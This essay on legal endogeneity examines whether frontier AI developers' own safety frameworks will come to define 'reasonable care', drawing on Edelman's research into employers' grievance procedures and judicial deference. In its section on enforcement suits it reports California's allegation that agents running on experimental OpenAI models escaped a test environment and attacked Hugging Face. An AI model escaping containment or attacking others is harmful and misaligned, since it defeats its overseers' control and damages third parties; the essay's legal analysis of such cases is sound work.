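# Legal endogeneity and frontier AI: whether developers' own practices will define what the law requires

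## Open-ended legal duties and the safety frameworks developers write

Legal endogeneity is the process by which organizations' practices shape the meaning of the laws that regulate them. The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman developed the idea from studies of employers, who responded to vague anti-discrimination statutes by creating their own policies and offices, which judges later accepted as compliance. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, may now be in a similar position. California, New York and Illinois have passed statutes on severe risks from these models, and negligence law requires everyone to take reasonable care. Neither the statutes nor negligence law lists in detail what a developer must do, but the developers have written such lists themselves.

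### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies the required conduct in advance, while a standard names a quality, such as "reasonable care" or "adequate safeguards", and leaves someone to decide later whether particular conduct had it. In *From Principles to Rules*, a study of how to regulate frontier AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 70 mph speed limit, which is a rule that a speed camera can enforce. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard (they call it a principle), and whoever applies it has to consider the circumstances. Most legal duties fall somewhere between the two. Technical standards, such as those of the International Organization for Standardization, are not standards in this sense and often consist of detailed rules.

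Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) argues that rules usually take more work to create, because the lawmaker has to determine the right conduct beforehand. Standards take more work to use, because each person has to work out what the standard demands and a court has to work it out again afterwards. A rule is therefore worth the extra work when many people do the same thing repeatedly, as drivers do. Frontier AI is different because few companies develop it and each new model presents them with somewhat different risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53, the state's 2025 statute, covers roughly five to eight companies.

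Legislatures also have reason to prefer standards here because they do not know what specific rules to write. Schuett and colleagues point out that lawmakers can draft a principle before it is clear which behavior would be adequate, leaving companies, which are more likely to have the expertise, to work that out. Rules for a new technology also go out of date. For example, SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), but Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, warn that more efficient methods could produce riskier models below that threshold.

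Compliance with a standard is harder to verify than compliance with a rule, and enforcement costs more. Standards also shift some responsibility to the regulated companies, which can leave gaps in accountability. For these reasons, Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with high-level principles only if regulators and third parties closely watch how developers comply, and if there is an urgent effort to build up regulators' capacity. They say the regime should become more rule-based over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, similarly recommends using the industry's expertise while independently checking its safety claims, an approach it calls "trust but verify."

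Much of this depends on regulators being better at assessing company practices than at writing detailed rules, which is one of the assumptions Schuett and colleagues list. That is plausible, but a regulator with little expertise may end up assessing a company by whatever measure the company supplies. American nuclear regulation moved from detailed requirements towards principles starting in the 1990s, but it offers only limited reassurance. Nuclear regulators at first knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, an advantage AI regulators have not had.

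### Who gives a standard its content

Regulated companies are the first to interpret an open-ended legal duty. A company training a model this year cannot wait three years for a verdict to learn what "reasonable care" required, so it acts on what its lawyers and engineers think the term probably means. Regulators make the duty more specific by issuing guidance and choosing whom to pursue. If a dispute reaches an American court, the judge decides what the legal test is and whether the evidence justifies a trial. If there is a trial, a jury usually decides whether the defendant met the test.

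Juries rarely give reasons, and a verdict binds only the parties, so other companies learn more from judges' written opinions. Many disputes settle without a verdict or an opinion, and the rest of the industry studies the settlement terms for hints about what will satisfy the next plaintiff.

Kaplow identified a drawback of this order of events. When people can easily work out how a rule applies to them, they are more likely to follow it than a standard that acquires its content only after they have acted. This order can also give companies influence over the law, because their own reading of a new duty may be the only detailed one for years, and a judge or regulator who later interprets the duty can readily use it.

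### What a safety framework contains

Frontier developers set out their reading of open-ended legal duties in safety frameworks, documents that explain how each company assesses and reduces severe risks from its models. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, before the statutes were enacted, and sixteen companies committed to doing so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the twelve frameworks that existed at the time.

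Most frameworks are built around a conditional promise, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the science, calls an "if-then commitment". The developer promises that if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a capability threshold, it will apply safeguards such as monitoring, limits on access, or training the model to refuse dangerous requests. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer uses evaluations, which are tests of what a model can or tends to do.

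OpenAI's framework, in the version that METR quoted in December 2025, shows how the parts connect:

1. **Threshold.** OpenAI rated a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it could give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.
2. **Evaluation.** Developers test for this sort of ability with questions that biology experts help to design, and with uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps a novice.
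3. **Safeguard.** A model that reached High needed "robust and effective" safeguards before deployment, and security controls while still in development.
4. **Release decision.** OpenAI undertook not to deploy the model until those safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

This is far more specific than "reasonable care", but the words that decide the outcome ("meaningful", "robust", "sufficiently") are themselves standards, and OpenAI applies them to its own model. The evaluations do not always give a clear answer either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. An earlier update in the series, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, observed that the level of risk a company accepts is often implicit.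 Outsiders have to infer it from the company's actions, such as delaying a release, because it is not based on a measured level of harm.

The frameworks also differ from one another. In METR's comparison, all twelve companies described safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the document. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a deployment. Only seven committed to evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. Without such evaluations, a model can stay below a threshold simply because the testers did not push it hard enough.

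A framework covers a company's models in general. For a particular model, developers publish a system card, usually at release, which describes the model's abilities, evaluations, results and safeguards. SB 53 has made part of this material compulsory. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that at each release, a large developer must publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and how it complied with its own framework, though it may redact trade secrets and security details. A lawyer who sues a developer will therefore often be able to compare what the company promised to do with what it reports having done.

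### Negligence suits and enforcement suits

Those documents could come before a court in two main ways. The first is a negligence suit, in which someone seeks compensation for harm they suffered. The plaintiff has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure.

In an enforcement suit, a state's attorney general (its chief legal officer) sues on the public's behalf, so there doesn't need to be an injured plaintiff. These suits commonly seek civil penalties (fines without a criminal conviction) and an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). California filed one against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public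 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. The injunction may matter more than the money. It has to be definite enough for the company to obey, so a judge who orders better safeguards must at some point approve a text that describes them.

In either kind of suit, the effect of following a safety framework depends on how much weight the law gives to compliance. Suppose a developer fully complied with its framework and its model still contributed to a disaster. If compliance is only evidence of reasonable care, the jury considers it but may still find the company careless. If compliance creates a presumption, the court assumes the developer was careful unless the other side shows otherwise, which is hard when the developer holds most of the information. If a statute makes compliance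 conclusive proof, the court must accept that the developer took reasonable care. A legislature that wants to protect companies can create a safe harbor, a rule that shields a firm from liability, completely or by presumption, if the firm meets stated conditions.

### Three versions of the question

When a court or regulator must decide whether a frontier developer did enough, will it measure the developer by a test that developers wrote?

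There is already good reason to think that developers' practices have influenced the statutes. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reviewed legislation up to June 2026. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the most pro-regulatory state proposals failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Brookings likewise says that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. But a legislature that copies a practice does so in public and can choose differently the next year. The harder question is how judges and regulators will interpret the words that legislatures left open, and in that setting "a test that developers wrote" could mean several things.

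Suppose a developer's framework promises two rounds of testing before release, but the developer runs only one, while its competitors all run three. Someone then uses the developer's model to do serious damage.

A court might hold the company to its own promise of two rounds of testing. SB 53 works this way. Singer and Phillips-Robins explain that the law prescribes no standards or methods for a framework but requires the company to follow the one it wrote. A court hearing a claim that a company misled the public about its safeguards would also judge the company by its own statements. The developer writes the standard it must meet, and may amend it if it publishes the change and a justification within thirty days. But its promise does not bind other companies, so a rival that never promised testing would not break a promise by skipping it. One danger is that cautious lawyers will advise companies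 to promise less.

The court might instead look at the three rounds of testing that competitors run. Lawyers call this shared practice industry custom, and no single company sets it. The developer would then fall short even if it had kept its own promise. But if the whole industry tests too little, every company would meet the standard. Custom may also be hard to establish among a dozen companies when only seven of them commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities.

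In the version closest to Edelman's theory, a court or regulator could draw on company promises and common practice to set a general legal test. It could hold, for example, that reasonable care in releasing a frontier model includes setting a capability threshold, testing the model against it, and withholding the model until the safeguards are sufficient. That test would bind companies that had never published a framework, including ones founded later. This version would also be the hardest to detect, because a judge could present the test as common sense without mentioning its source.

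California's suit against OpenAI shows how easily different standards for judging a developer can be mixed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which measures the company against its own promises. It also alleges that OpenAI lacked the safeguards needed to protect the public adequately, and judging that requires a standard from outside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This remark to the press may never become a legal defense, but it invites a comparison with OpenAI's peers.

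A court could also reject all three and ask whether one more precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, with testimony from experts independent of the industry. The framework would then be one piece of evidence among many, and a developer could lose the case even if it had kept every promise in the framework and done as much as its competitors.

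## Legal endogeneity: how an organization's practices become the meaning of a law

Something endogenous comes from inside the system it affects. Edelman (2004) applied the word to law in *Rivers of Law and Contested Terrain* because she thought a law's meaning takes shape partly inside the workplaces and markets it regulates.

Nearly every American company has a policy against discrimination, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented in senior jobs and tend to earn less. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) attributes this partly to how managers interpreted a vague law. The book follows that law from Congress into the workplace and then into the courts. In the preface, she contrasts her view with that of the sociologist Philip Selznick, who believed that organizations tend naturally towards fairness and the rule of law. She puts more weight on how little the law restrains power inside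 an organization.

### Ambiguous law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but Congress did not clearly define discrimination. An employer plainly could not refuse to hire Black applicants, but it was less clear whether it could use a test that white applicants passed more often, or let supervisors promote whoever impressed them.

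According to *Organizations and Law*, a guide to Edelman's work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, her 1992 article *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* identifies three features of a law that leave organizations to work out its meaning: ambiguity, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. If a law regulates procedures more than results, an employer can offer a new procedure as proof of compliance even when the same sort of people keep getting the jobs. If enforcement is weak, few employers hear from an official that they have misread the law. Until 1972, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible for Title VII, could investigate complaints and try to settle them but could not sue an employer.

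### Professionals who explain the legal risk

Most managers learn about the law from personnel officers, lawyers and consultants rather than from court opinions. A serious legal threat makes these professionals' expertise more valuable. In another 1992 article, Edelman, Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger argued that such professionals had inflated the threat of lawsuits over unlawful firing.

Edelman's main example is the internal grievance procedure, which lets employees complain to someone within the company about unfair treatment. Edelman said that an employer who went to a workshop on civil rights law in 2004 would hear that a grievance procedure saved money in two ways. Employees would settle their complaints internally instead of suing, and if one did sue, the procedure would help show that the employer had treated people fairly.

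Professionals had been spreading this advice since the late 1960s, before courts accepted a grievance procedure as a defense and without real data showing that the procedures prevented lawsuits. In *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger called the belief that such procedures work a "rational myth", meaning a story about what sensible organizations do that people accept without checking whether it is true. Their research suggested that grievance procedures did not reduce the risk of lawsuits and might simply lead employees to file more internal complaints.

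Through this advice, managers came to see a ban on discrimination as a risk of being sued, and they already had a recommended way to reduce that risk.

### The spread of symbolic structures

Employers then adopted what the professionals recommended. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, argued that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s had made arbitrary treatment of employees look illegitimate. The pressure was greatest on employers that were close to the public sphere, had large workforces, or had a separate personnel department. She used these differences to explain why some organizations extended formal grievance procedures to nonunion employees faster than others.

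Employers also copied one another. If one company's procedure survived a legal challenge, or never attracted one, other companies had reason to consider it safe. Before the civil rights movement, grievance procedures existed mainly in unionized workplaces. By the end of the 1990s, more than 80% of American workplaces had them.

Edelman calls such procedures symbolic structures, meaning policies, offices or procedures that signal compliance whether or not they achieve the law's aim. A grievance procedure works well as a signal because it resembles a court, with a complaint, a hearing for both sides and a decision. Once most large employers have one, a large employer without one looks careless. At this stage compliance has a familiar form that no legislature or court has prescribed.

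### Managerialization

A company with a grievance procedure needs somebody to run it. Suppose a woman complains that her supervisor gives women the worst shifts. The company's complaint handler talks to both of them, records a "communication problem", sends the supervisor on a course, and changes the schedule. The woman may be satisfied, but nobody has decided whether the company discriminated, and the next woman who complains will find no record that it did.

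Edelman uses the term "managerialization" for the recasting of legal duties in the terms and aims of management. She found that complaint handlers often treated allegations of discrimination as personality conflicts or poor management. The handlers usually had business backgrounds and contacts, and their careers depended on loyalty to the company. Employees sometimes came to describe their own complaints the same way. Others never complained, because they feared retaliation or did not want to think of themselves as victims.

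Managerialization also gave companies a reason to keep these structures when legal pressure eased. Employers kept creating equal opportunity offices after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the 1980s, because managers had begun to justify the offices as an efficient way to keep workers loyal and productive. By then an employer could sincerely believe that good management and compliance with civil rights law were the same thing.

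### Symbolic structures in disputes

When an employee does consider suing, both sides work with the structures the company has built. The employee may decide not to sue because the company has already investigated and told her nothing unlawful happened. A lawyer may turn down her case for the same reason. If she does sue, the company's lawyers will produce the policy, the training records and the investigator's report.

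Her own lawyer may also rely on the policy, by arguing that the company broke it. This can work, but the judge may then measure the company against a policy it wrote itself. Edelman says that ideas about the law that develop within companies influence both plaintiffs' and defendants' lawyers. A judge may therefore hear opposing arguments from lawyers who both assume that a proper complaint procedure is what the law requires.

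### Reference, relevance and deference

The last stage takes place in court. Edelman, Linda Krieger, Scott Eliason and colleagues studied it in 2011 using 1,024 federal court opinions. In her *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Edelman describes this study as the central empirical test of her theory. The researchers distinguished three degrees to which a judge can take up a symbolic structure: referring to it, treating it as relevant to whether the employer broke the law, and deferring to it.

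Edelman uses "deference" to describe a judge who infers from the existence of a structure that an organization complied, without asking whether the structure works. Lawyers usually use the word when a court accepts the judgment of another public body, such as an agency.

An invented case shows the difference. Dana Reed, a Black warehouse worker, applies to become a shift manager, and the company promotes a white colleague with less experience. The company has an equal opportunity policy and a promotions panel that scores candidates against written criteria. Reed sues, and the company asks the judge to rule in its favor without a trial.

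- **Reference.** The judge mentions the policy and the panel while describing the company. She then compares the two candidates' records, finds that a jury could conclude that race explained the choice, and orders a trial. The panel plays no part in her reasoning.
- **Relevance.** The judge reasons that a panel with written criteria could have prevented a biased choice, so she looks at what it did. The records show that Reed got the higher score and that a supervisor overruled the panel. The judge orders a trial.
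- **Deference.** The judge notes that the company has an equal opportunity policy and a promotions panel. She concludes that it chose fairly and dismisses the case without asking how the panel scored Reed or whether anyone followed its advice.

A judge can treat the company's panel as relevant and still rule against the company. Nor does a ruling for the company prove deference. If the records had shown that the panel scored everyone carefully and that Reed came last, a judge could have examined them closely and ruled for the company on that basis. Anyone looking for deference therefore has to read the judge's reasoning as well as the result.

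Judges have understandable reasons to defer. They can read a written policy but cannot observe a supervisor's motives directly. A grievance procedure also resembles the courts' own procedures, and Edelman says that courts seldom examine the substance of structures that are legal in form. She thinks judges usually defer "unwittingly", without considering that the practice they accept as reasonable may favor the employer.

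A ruling of this kind also changes the advice professionals give. A personnel officer who once guessed that a grievance procedure would protect the company can now cite a court opinion to support that view. More employers then adopt the procedure, more defendants rely on it, and later judges see it as normal practice. Courts can therefore make a belief about legal protection true even if it was wrong when people began to repeat it.

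### How the Supreme Court came to recognize a defense

This happened in sexual harassment law over about three decades. As late as the 1970s, grievance procedures had no recognized value as a legal defense, but employers' advisers were recommending them. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), Mechelle Vinson, a former employee of the bank, said that her supervisor had sexually harassed her for years. The bank tried to defend itself in the Supreme Court by pointing to its policy against discrimination and its grievance procedure, which Vinson had never used.

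The Court rejected the idea that this automatically protected the bank. The policy did not specifically address sexual harassment, and the procedure apparently required Vinson to complain first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing. But the Court said the bank's argument might have been substantially stronger if its procedures had done more to encourage victims to come forward. In the 2011 study's terms, the Court treated the procedure as relevant and then examined it. According to Edelman, courts afterwards became more receptive to the grievance procedure defense, and employers' lawyers became more likely to raise it.

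The Supreme Court formally recognized a defense in two cases that it decided on the same day in 1998. Beth Ann Faragher had worked as a lifeguard for the city of Boca Raton, Florida, and Kimberly Ellerth had been a salesperson at Burlington Industries, a textile company. Both said that supervisors had harassed them. The Court held that an employer is generally liable when a supervisor creates a hostile working environment. If the supervisor took no tangible action against the employee, such as firing or demoting her, the employer can avoid liability by proving two things:

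1. The employer took reasonable care to prevent harassment and to correct it promptly.
2. The employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities that the employer provided to prevent or correct the harassment, or to avoid harm in some other way.

The Court said that an employer does not need an anti-harassment policy with a complaint procedure in every case, but such a policy is the obvious way to prove the first point. An employee's unreasonable failure to use the procedure will normally prove the second. Edelman describes the result as an obligation to use internal procedures before going to court. This somewhat overstates the rule, because an employee who had good reason not to complain can still win, and the employer cannot use the defense if the harassment ended in a firing or demotion. An employee who stays silent still takes a serious legal risk that she did not face in 1970.

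Justice Kennedy's opinion in *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* also described Title VII as designed to encourage anti-harassment policies and effective grievance mechanisms. The ban on discrimination that Congress enacted in 1964 mentions neither. Employers had built both in the years since, and the Court treated them as part of the statute's purpose.

The order of events fits Edelman's theory, but it does not prove that employers' practices caused the ruling. The EEOC had urged employers in 1980 to take steps to prevent harassment, so the Court could draw on an agency's guidance as well as on what employers were already doing. The Court also relied on an old principle of injury law, that victims should take reasonable steps to limit the harm they suffer. The justices might have created a similar defense even if grievance procedures had been rare, though they would have found it harder to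 explain what an employer should do to qualify for it.

The Court also did not say that having a written policy was enough. Faragher won her case, partly because the city had never distributed its harassment policy to the lifeguards. Whether judges defer to employers under the 1998 rule depends on how they apply the words "reasonable care". One judge may be satisfied with a page in the employee handbook, while another asks whether employees knew about the page, whether they trusted the person named on it, and what happened to those who complained. A judge in a negligence suit against an AI developer would also have to interpret "reasonable care", and could be as strict or as lenient about a safety framework.

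### Capture, lobbying, evasion and delegation

People sometimes confuse legal endogeneity with other ways companies influence the law, such as lobbying. Lobbyists try to change what a statute will say before the legislature passes it, while Edelman's theory is mainly about how its words are interpreted afterwards. For example, the wording of Title VII's ban on sex discrimination can stay the same while judges change their minds about what an employer must do to comply.

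Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, perhaps because its officials hope to work there later or depend on the industry's political support. Deference to a company's practices does not require any such relationship. A federal judge with lifetime tenure and no ties to a company may still assume that it treats its employees fairly because it has a well-designed complaint procedure. Conflict-of-interest rules would do little to prevent such deference.

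Deliberate evasion is also different, because a company that evades the law knows it is doing so. It might forge training records, or set up a complaint office and tell the staff to reject every complaint. Edelman acknowledges that some grievance procedures are shams, while others involve serious investigations. Her theory explains why a court might accept both kinds, and it applies even if no employer means to deceive anyone.

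Delegation is the hardest of these to separate from endogeneity. Legislatures and agencies sometimes openly ask companies to write their own rules, or promise to treat them more leniently if they do. Krawiec points out in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that American law in many fields, including environmental, securities and health care law, reduces or removes an organization's liability if it has "effective" internal compliance structures. Lawmakers who do this make a public choice that they can limit or reverse, for instance by requiring an outside audit or withdrawing the benefit if it turns out to protect careless companies.

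California's SB 53 delegates in this way, so a court that penalizes an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework is applying the legislature's choice. If a court used the same frameworks to define reasonable care for every developer, it would be making that choice itself.

Delegation can also lead to endogeneity. A legislature that rewards "effective" compliance structures knowingly gives companies a role, but someone still has to decide what "effective" means. If courts decide by looking at what most companies have, companies will have more influence than the legislature chose to give them. Krawiec argues that little evidence shows that internal compliance structures reduce misconduct, so the lawmakers who offered the reward may also have assumed that these structures work.

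### Good faith and structures that work

Edelman's account does not require anyone to act in bad faith. The personnel officer may want fair treatment for employees, the company's lawyer may give honest advice about an uncertain law, and the judge may believe that a good complaint procedure helps victims more than years of litigation would. The judge may be right, since employees can often reach a complaint office more easily than a court and do not have to present their problem as a legal claim. According to the theory, these individually reasonable decisions can together produce a legal test that nobody deliberately chose and that employers influenced far more than employees did.

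The term "symbolic" describes what a structure signals, and a structure can signal compliance while also doing its job. A grievance procedure that uncovers discrimination and stops it is still symbolic in this sense. So is an AI developer's safety framework, however much it reduces the risk from the developer's models. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, says that future research should examine, among other questions, the conditions under which symbolic structures might be effective.

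A court can avoid deference without settling that question in general, because it only has to examine the structure at issue in the case. In an employment case, the judge could ask how many complaints the company upheld in the past five years, what it did about them, and how many of the people who complained still work there.

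## Evidence for the theory in employment, consumer and privacy law

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined how often judges asked questions of this kind in a random sample of 1,024 opinions from federal employment discrimination cases between 1965 and 1999. It concluded that deference, in Edelman's sense, had become more common. Research on legal endogeneity in other fields relies mostly on interviews and observation, so much of the case for the theory depends on how reliable this study is.

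### How the researchers identified deference

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) uses the same opinions and explains how the researchers selected them. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for federal decisions under five civil rights statutes, including Title VII and the laws against age discrimination and unequal pay. They found 34,578 opinions from district courts, which hold trials, and 16,604 from circuit courts, which hear appeals. They put each group in date order and took every fiftieth opinion. If it did not decide the merits of a discrimination claim, they moved on to the next one that did. They left out disability cases because the duty to accommodate a disabled employee made deference hard to measure consistently.

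Law students who had taken a course in employment discrimination and then received at least 100 hours of training read each opinion. They recorded how the judge treated 45 types of structure, such as antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures, employee handbooks and layoff plans. They counted three forms of deference: relying on a structure without asking whether it was adequate, calling it adequate despite strong evidence in the opinion that it was not, and relying on it while admitting it was inadequate.

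In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court reversed a trial judge's finding that the hospital had fired a man because of his race. One of its reasons was that he had not used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The court also did not question the hospital's claim that it had been reducing its workforce, although he was the only person who lost his job.

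In 2000, just after the sample period, a New York district court decided *Leopold v. Baccarat*. The judge acknowledged a serious flaw in the employer's policy, which required employees to report harassment first to their immediate supervisor, who in this case was the alleged harasser. The policy also did not promise to protect employees from retaliation. The judge still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do." Fourteen years earlier, in *Meritor*, the Supreme Court had criticized a procedure that also required employees to report first to their supervisor.

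Other judges did examine what the employer had done. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company refused to promote a woman and cited its rule against employing relatives. The court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there, and that it had not mentioned the rule to her until she complained. Her promotion would not have broken the rule anyway, and she won. In *Schartz v. Unified School District No. 512* (1997), a Kansas school district won after the court checked that the district had followed its disciplinary policy before dismissing a teacher. The researchers did not count either case as deference.

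The coders counted even a minimal analysis of a structure as scrutiny, so the study probably undercounts judges who trusted employers too readily. But they did not assess whether a judge was right about a structure, so a judge who accepted an excellent grievance procedure without asking about it would count as deferring, even though the result might have been correct. The most subjective coding decisions concerned opinions that called an inadequate structure adequate. Two coders had to agree on these independently, and Krieger and colleagues got very similar results when they left them out.

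### How deference spread through the courts

Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly treated structures as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated, and increasingly deferred to them. Krieger and colleagues report that district court judges deferred to at least one structure in 20% to 30% of opinions during the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the circuit courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s judges deferred in almost 30% of opinions.

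Deference therefore appeared in the trial courts first. The appeals courts' later deference matters because a circuit court's precedents bind the district courts in its region. An employer's lawyer could cite an appellate opinion as authority, and a trial judge who wanted to look harder at a grievance procedure might have to explain why that opinion did not apply. Trial and appeals judges were both reading arguments from the same employers' lawyers while the same procedures spread through the economy, so the appeals judges may not have learned deference from the trial judges.

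The early figures also depend on few cases. The average opinion in the sample dates from 1990, and only about a third came from circuit courts, so the sample has few appellate opinions from the 1970s that could have shown deference. The published rates are seven-year moving averages, which make the trend look smoother than it was.

The figures show the share of all opinions in which a judge deferred, so the rate could also have risen because more employers had grievance procedures to mention. The theory makes a stronger prediction, that judges became more willing to trust a given procedure as it became more common. The 2011 study's analysis of when judges defer comes closer to testing this, because it treats each structure as a separate observation.

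Recorded deference could also rise without any change in judges' attitudes if more opinions responded to employers' requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. Judges usually discuss the employer's evidence at length in these opinions, which make up about half of the sample. They may have become more common after 1986, when the Supreme Court made it easier for defendants to obtain summary judgment.

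### Plaintiffs without clout and motives that judges cannot see

Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the legal theory depended on something about the organization that a judge could not observe.

Few plaintiffs in the data appear to have had much clout. About 9% of the opinions involved class actions, in which many employees sue together. A government agency or public interest group supported the plaintiff's side in 9%, and 16% of plaintiffs belonged to a union. Even if these groups never overlapped, about two thirds of the plaintiffs had none of this backing. An agency's lawyers can demand years of complaint records and pay an expert to analyze them. A plaintiff whose only lawyer is working for a share of any award may have no evidence about the procedure beyond her own experience, which a judge can dismiss as one person's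 opinion.

The condition about unobservable attributes mostly concerns intent. In a disparate treatment case, the plaintiff claims that the employer treated her worse because of her race, sex or another protected characteristic. Unless a manager admitted this, the judge has to infer the motive from indirect evidence, and a formal procedure may look like evidence that the motive was fair. In a hostile work environment case, by contrast, witnesses can describe what the harasser said and did.

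Judges deferred to employers' structures more often in disparate treatment cases than in hostile environment cases. This supports the theory, because judges who were simply following Supreme Court doctrine should have deferred most in harassment cases, where the Court had given complaint procedures a formal role. The comparison would be stronger if the sample did not end in 1999, only a year after the Court created the employer's defense. Neither condition is specific to employment law, and a lawsuit over an AI model could meet one without the other.

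### Whether deference decides cases

In 2015, Krieger and colleagues tested whether deference affected who won, which the 2011 study had not done. Their statistical model accounted for the type of claim, the court, the stage of the case, the year and several characteristics of the plaintiff. They counted any partial success as a win for the employee, and on that measure employees won 43% of the cases.

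The table shows the results in terms of odds, meaning an employee's chance of winning something divided by the chance of winning nothing.

| How the judge treated a structure | Average number of structures per opinion | Change in the employee's odds for each structure |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred to it | 0.40 | Down by about two thirds |
| Examined it and found it adequate | 0.22 | Down by about 70% |
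| Examined it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | Up almost seventyfold |

Employers benefited almost as much when a judge deferred to a structure without examining it as when the judge examined and approved it. For an employee with a 43% chance of winning, deference to one structure would lower that chance to about 20%, and approval after examination would lower it to about 19%.

The averages also show that judges examined about as many structures as they deferred to, and found nearly half of those they examined inadequate. This suggests that some employers would have lost if the judge had asked more questions. The share of inadequate structures may have been lower among those that went unexamined, because judges presumably looked harder at structures that seemed suspicious.

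A judge may also decide for the employer first and mention the policy afterwards to make the opinion more persuasive. Krieger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, because they could only read what judges wrote, but they give two reasons to doubt that it explains the whole pattern.

Krieger and colleagues found that the link between judges' deference and employees losing remained when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was stronger among liberal judges, which suggests that deference was not just a habit of conservative judges who wanted employers to win. In their model, each structure a judge deferred to reduced the employee's odds of winning by about 80% if the judge was clearly liberal, and by about half if the judge was clearly conservative. They suggest that liberal judges may be more impressed by procedures that resemble due process.

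Krieger and colleagues also looked separately at 450 opinions in which an employer sought summary judgment in a disparate treatment case. A judge at this stage must not draw inferences against the employee, but treating a policy as evidence of fair treatment does that. Deference was as strongly related to employer victories in these cases as in the full sample. The researchers think judges are unlikely to knowingly break such a clear rule to disguise a decision they had reached on other grounds. They conclude that judges often use a formal structure as a mental shortcut, without noticing that they are drawing an inference. The difference between liberal and conservative judges was no longer statistically significant in this smaller group.

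This makes deliberate manipulation less likely, but it leaves open the simpler explanation that some employees had weak cases. A judge who found little evidence of discrimination might mention the employer's policy without examining it, because the result did not depend on it. The model cannot fully separate these cases from those where deference changed the outcome, since nobody has an independent measure of how strong each case was.

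Krieger and colleagues reply that the theory does not require deference to cause the employer's victory, because such opinions encourage companies to rely on untested policies either way. This is a good argument about the advice companies receive, but it is less helpful for estimating how many employees lost cases they should have won.

Psychology experiments described by Krieger and colleagues give some support to the idea of a shortcut. Cheryl Kaiser and her coauthors gave people descriptions of invented organizations, some of which had diversity programs. White and male participants saw the organizations with programs as fairer to minorities and women, even when the facts showed that those groups had fared badly. The experimenters controlled who read about a program, so there is little doubt that reading about one caused the difference. But the experiments did not test judges reading a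 full set of evidence.

Even with decisions that courts did not officially publish, the Westlaw sample also leaves out most disputes, because most discrimination charges end before a judge writes an opinion. Krieger and colleagues believe this makes their estimates conservative, because some lawyers will turn away an employee who never used her company's complaint procedure. Settlements could have the opposite effect, because an employer whose grievance procedure is a sham has good reason to settle before a judge examines it. The procedures that reach judges would then be better than average, and judges who trusted them without checking would be right more often than the researchers' criticism implies.

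### Structures that change outcomes and structures that do not

The harm that deference does depends on whether the structures work. Krieger and colleagues draw on a 2006 study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, which followed the makeup of management at 708 private workplaces over about three decades. Structures that set concrete goals for an organization and held it accountable for them increased the number of women and minorities in management. An example is an agreement with the federal office that oversees government contractors, with targets and a timetable for hiring or promotion. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programs for minorities did little, and sometimes did harm.

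Dobbin and Kalev later studied harassment programs in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), using data from 805 companies over 32 years. They reasoned that women who suffer harassment often quit, so an effective program should lead to more women in management. The number of women managers fell after companies introduced grievance procedures for harassment and rose after companies trained managers to notice problems and intervene. The researchers could not observe harassment itself, and companies did not adopt the programs at random. Still, the result is awkward for the courts, because grievance procedures, which are central to the 1998 defense, performed worse than manager training, which the Supreme Court had not singled out.

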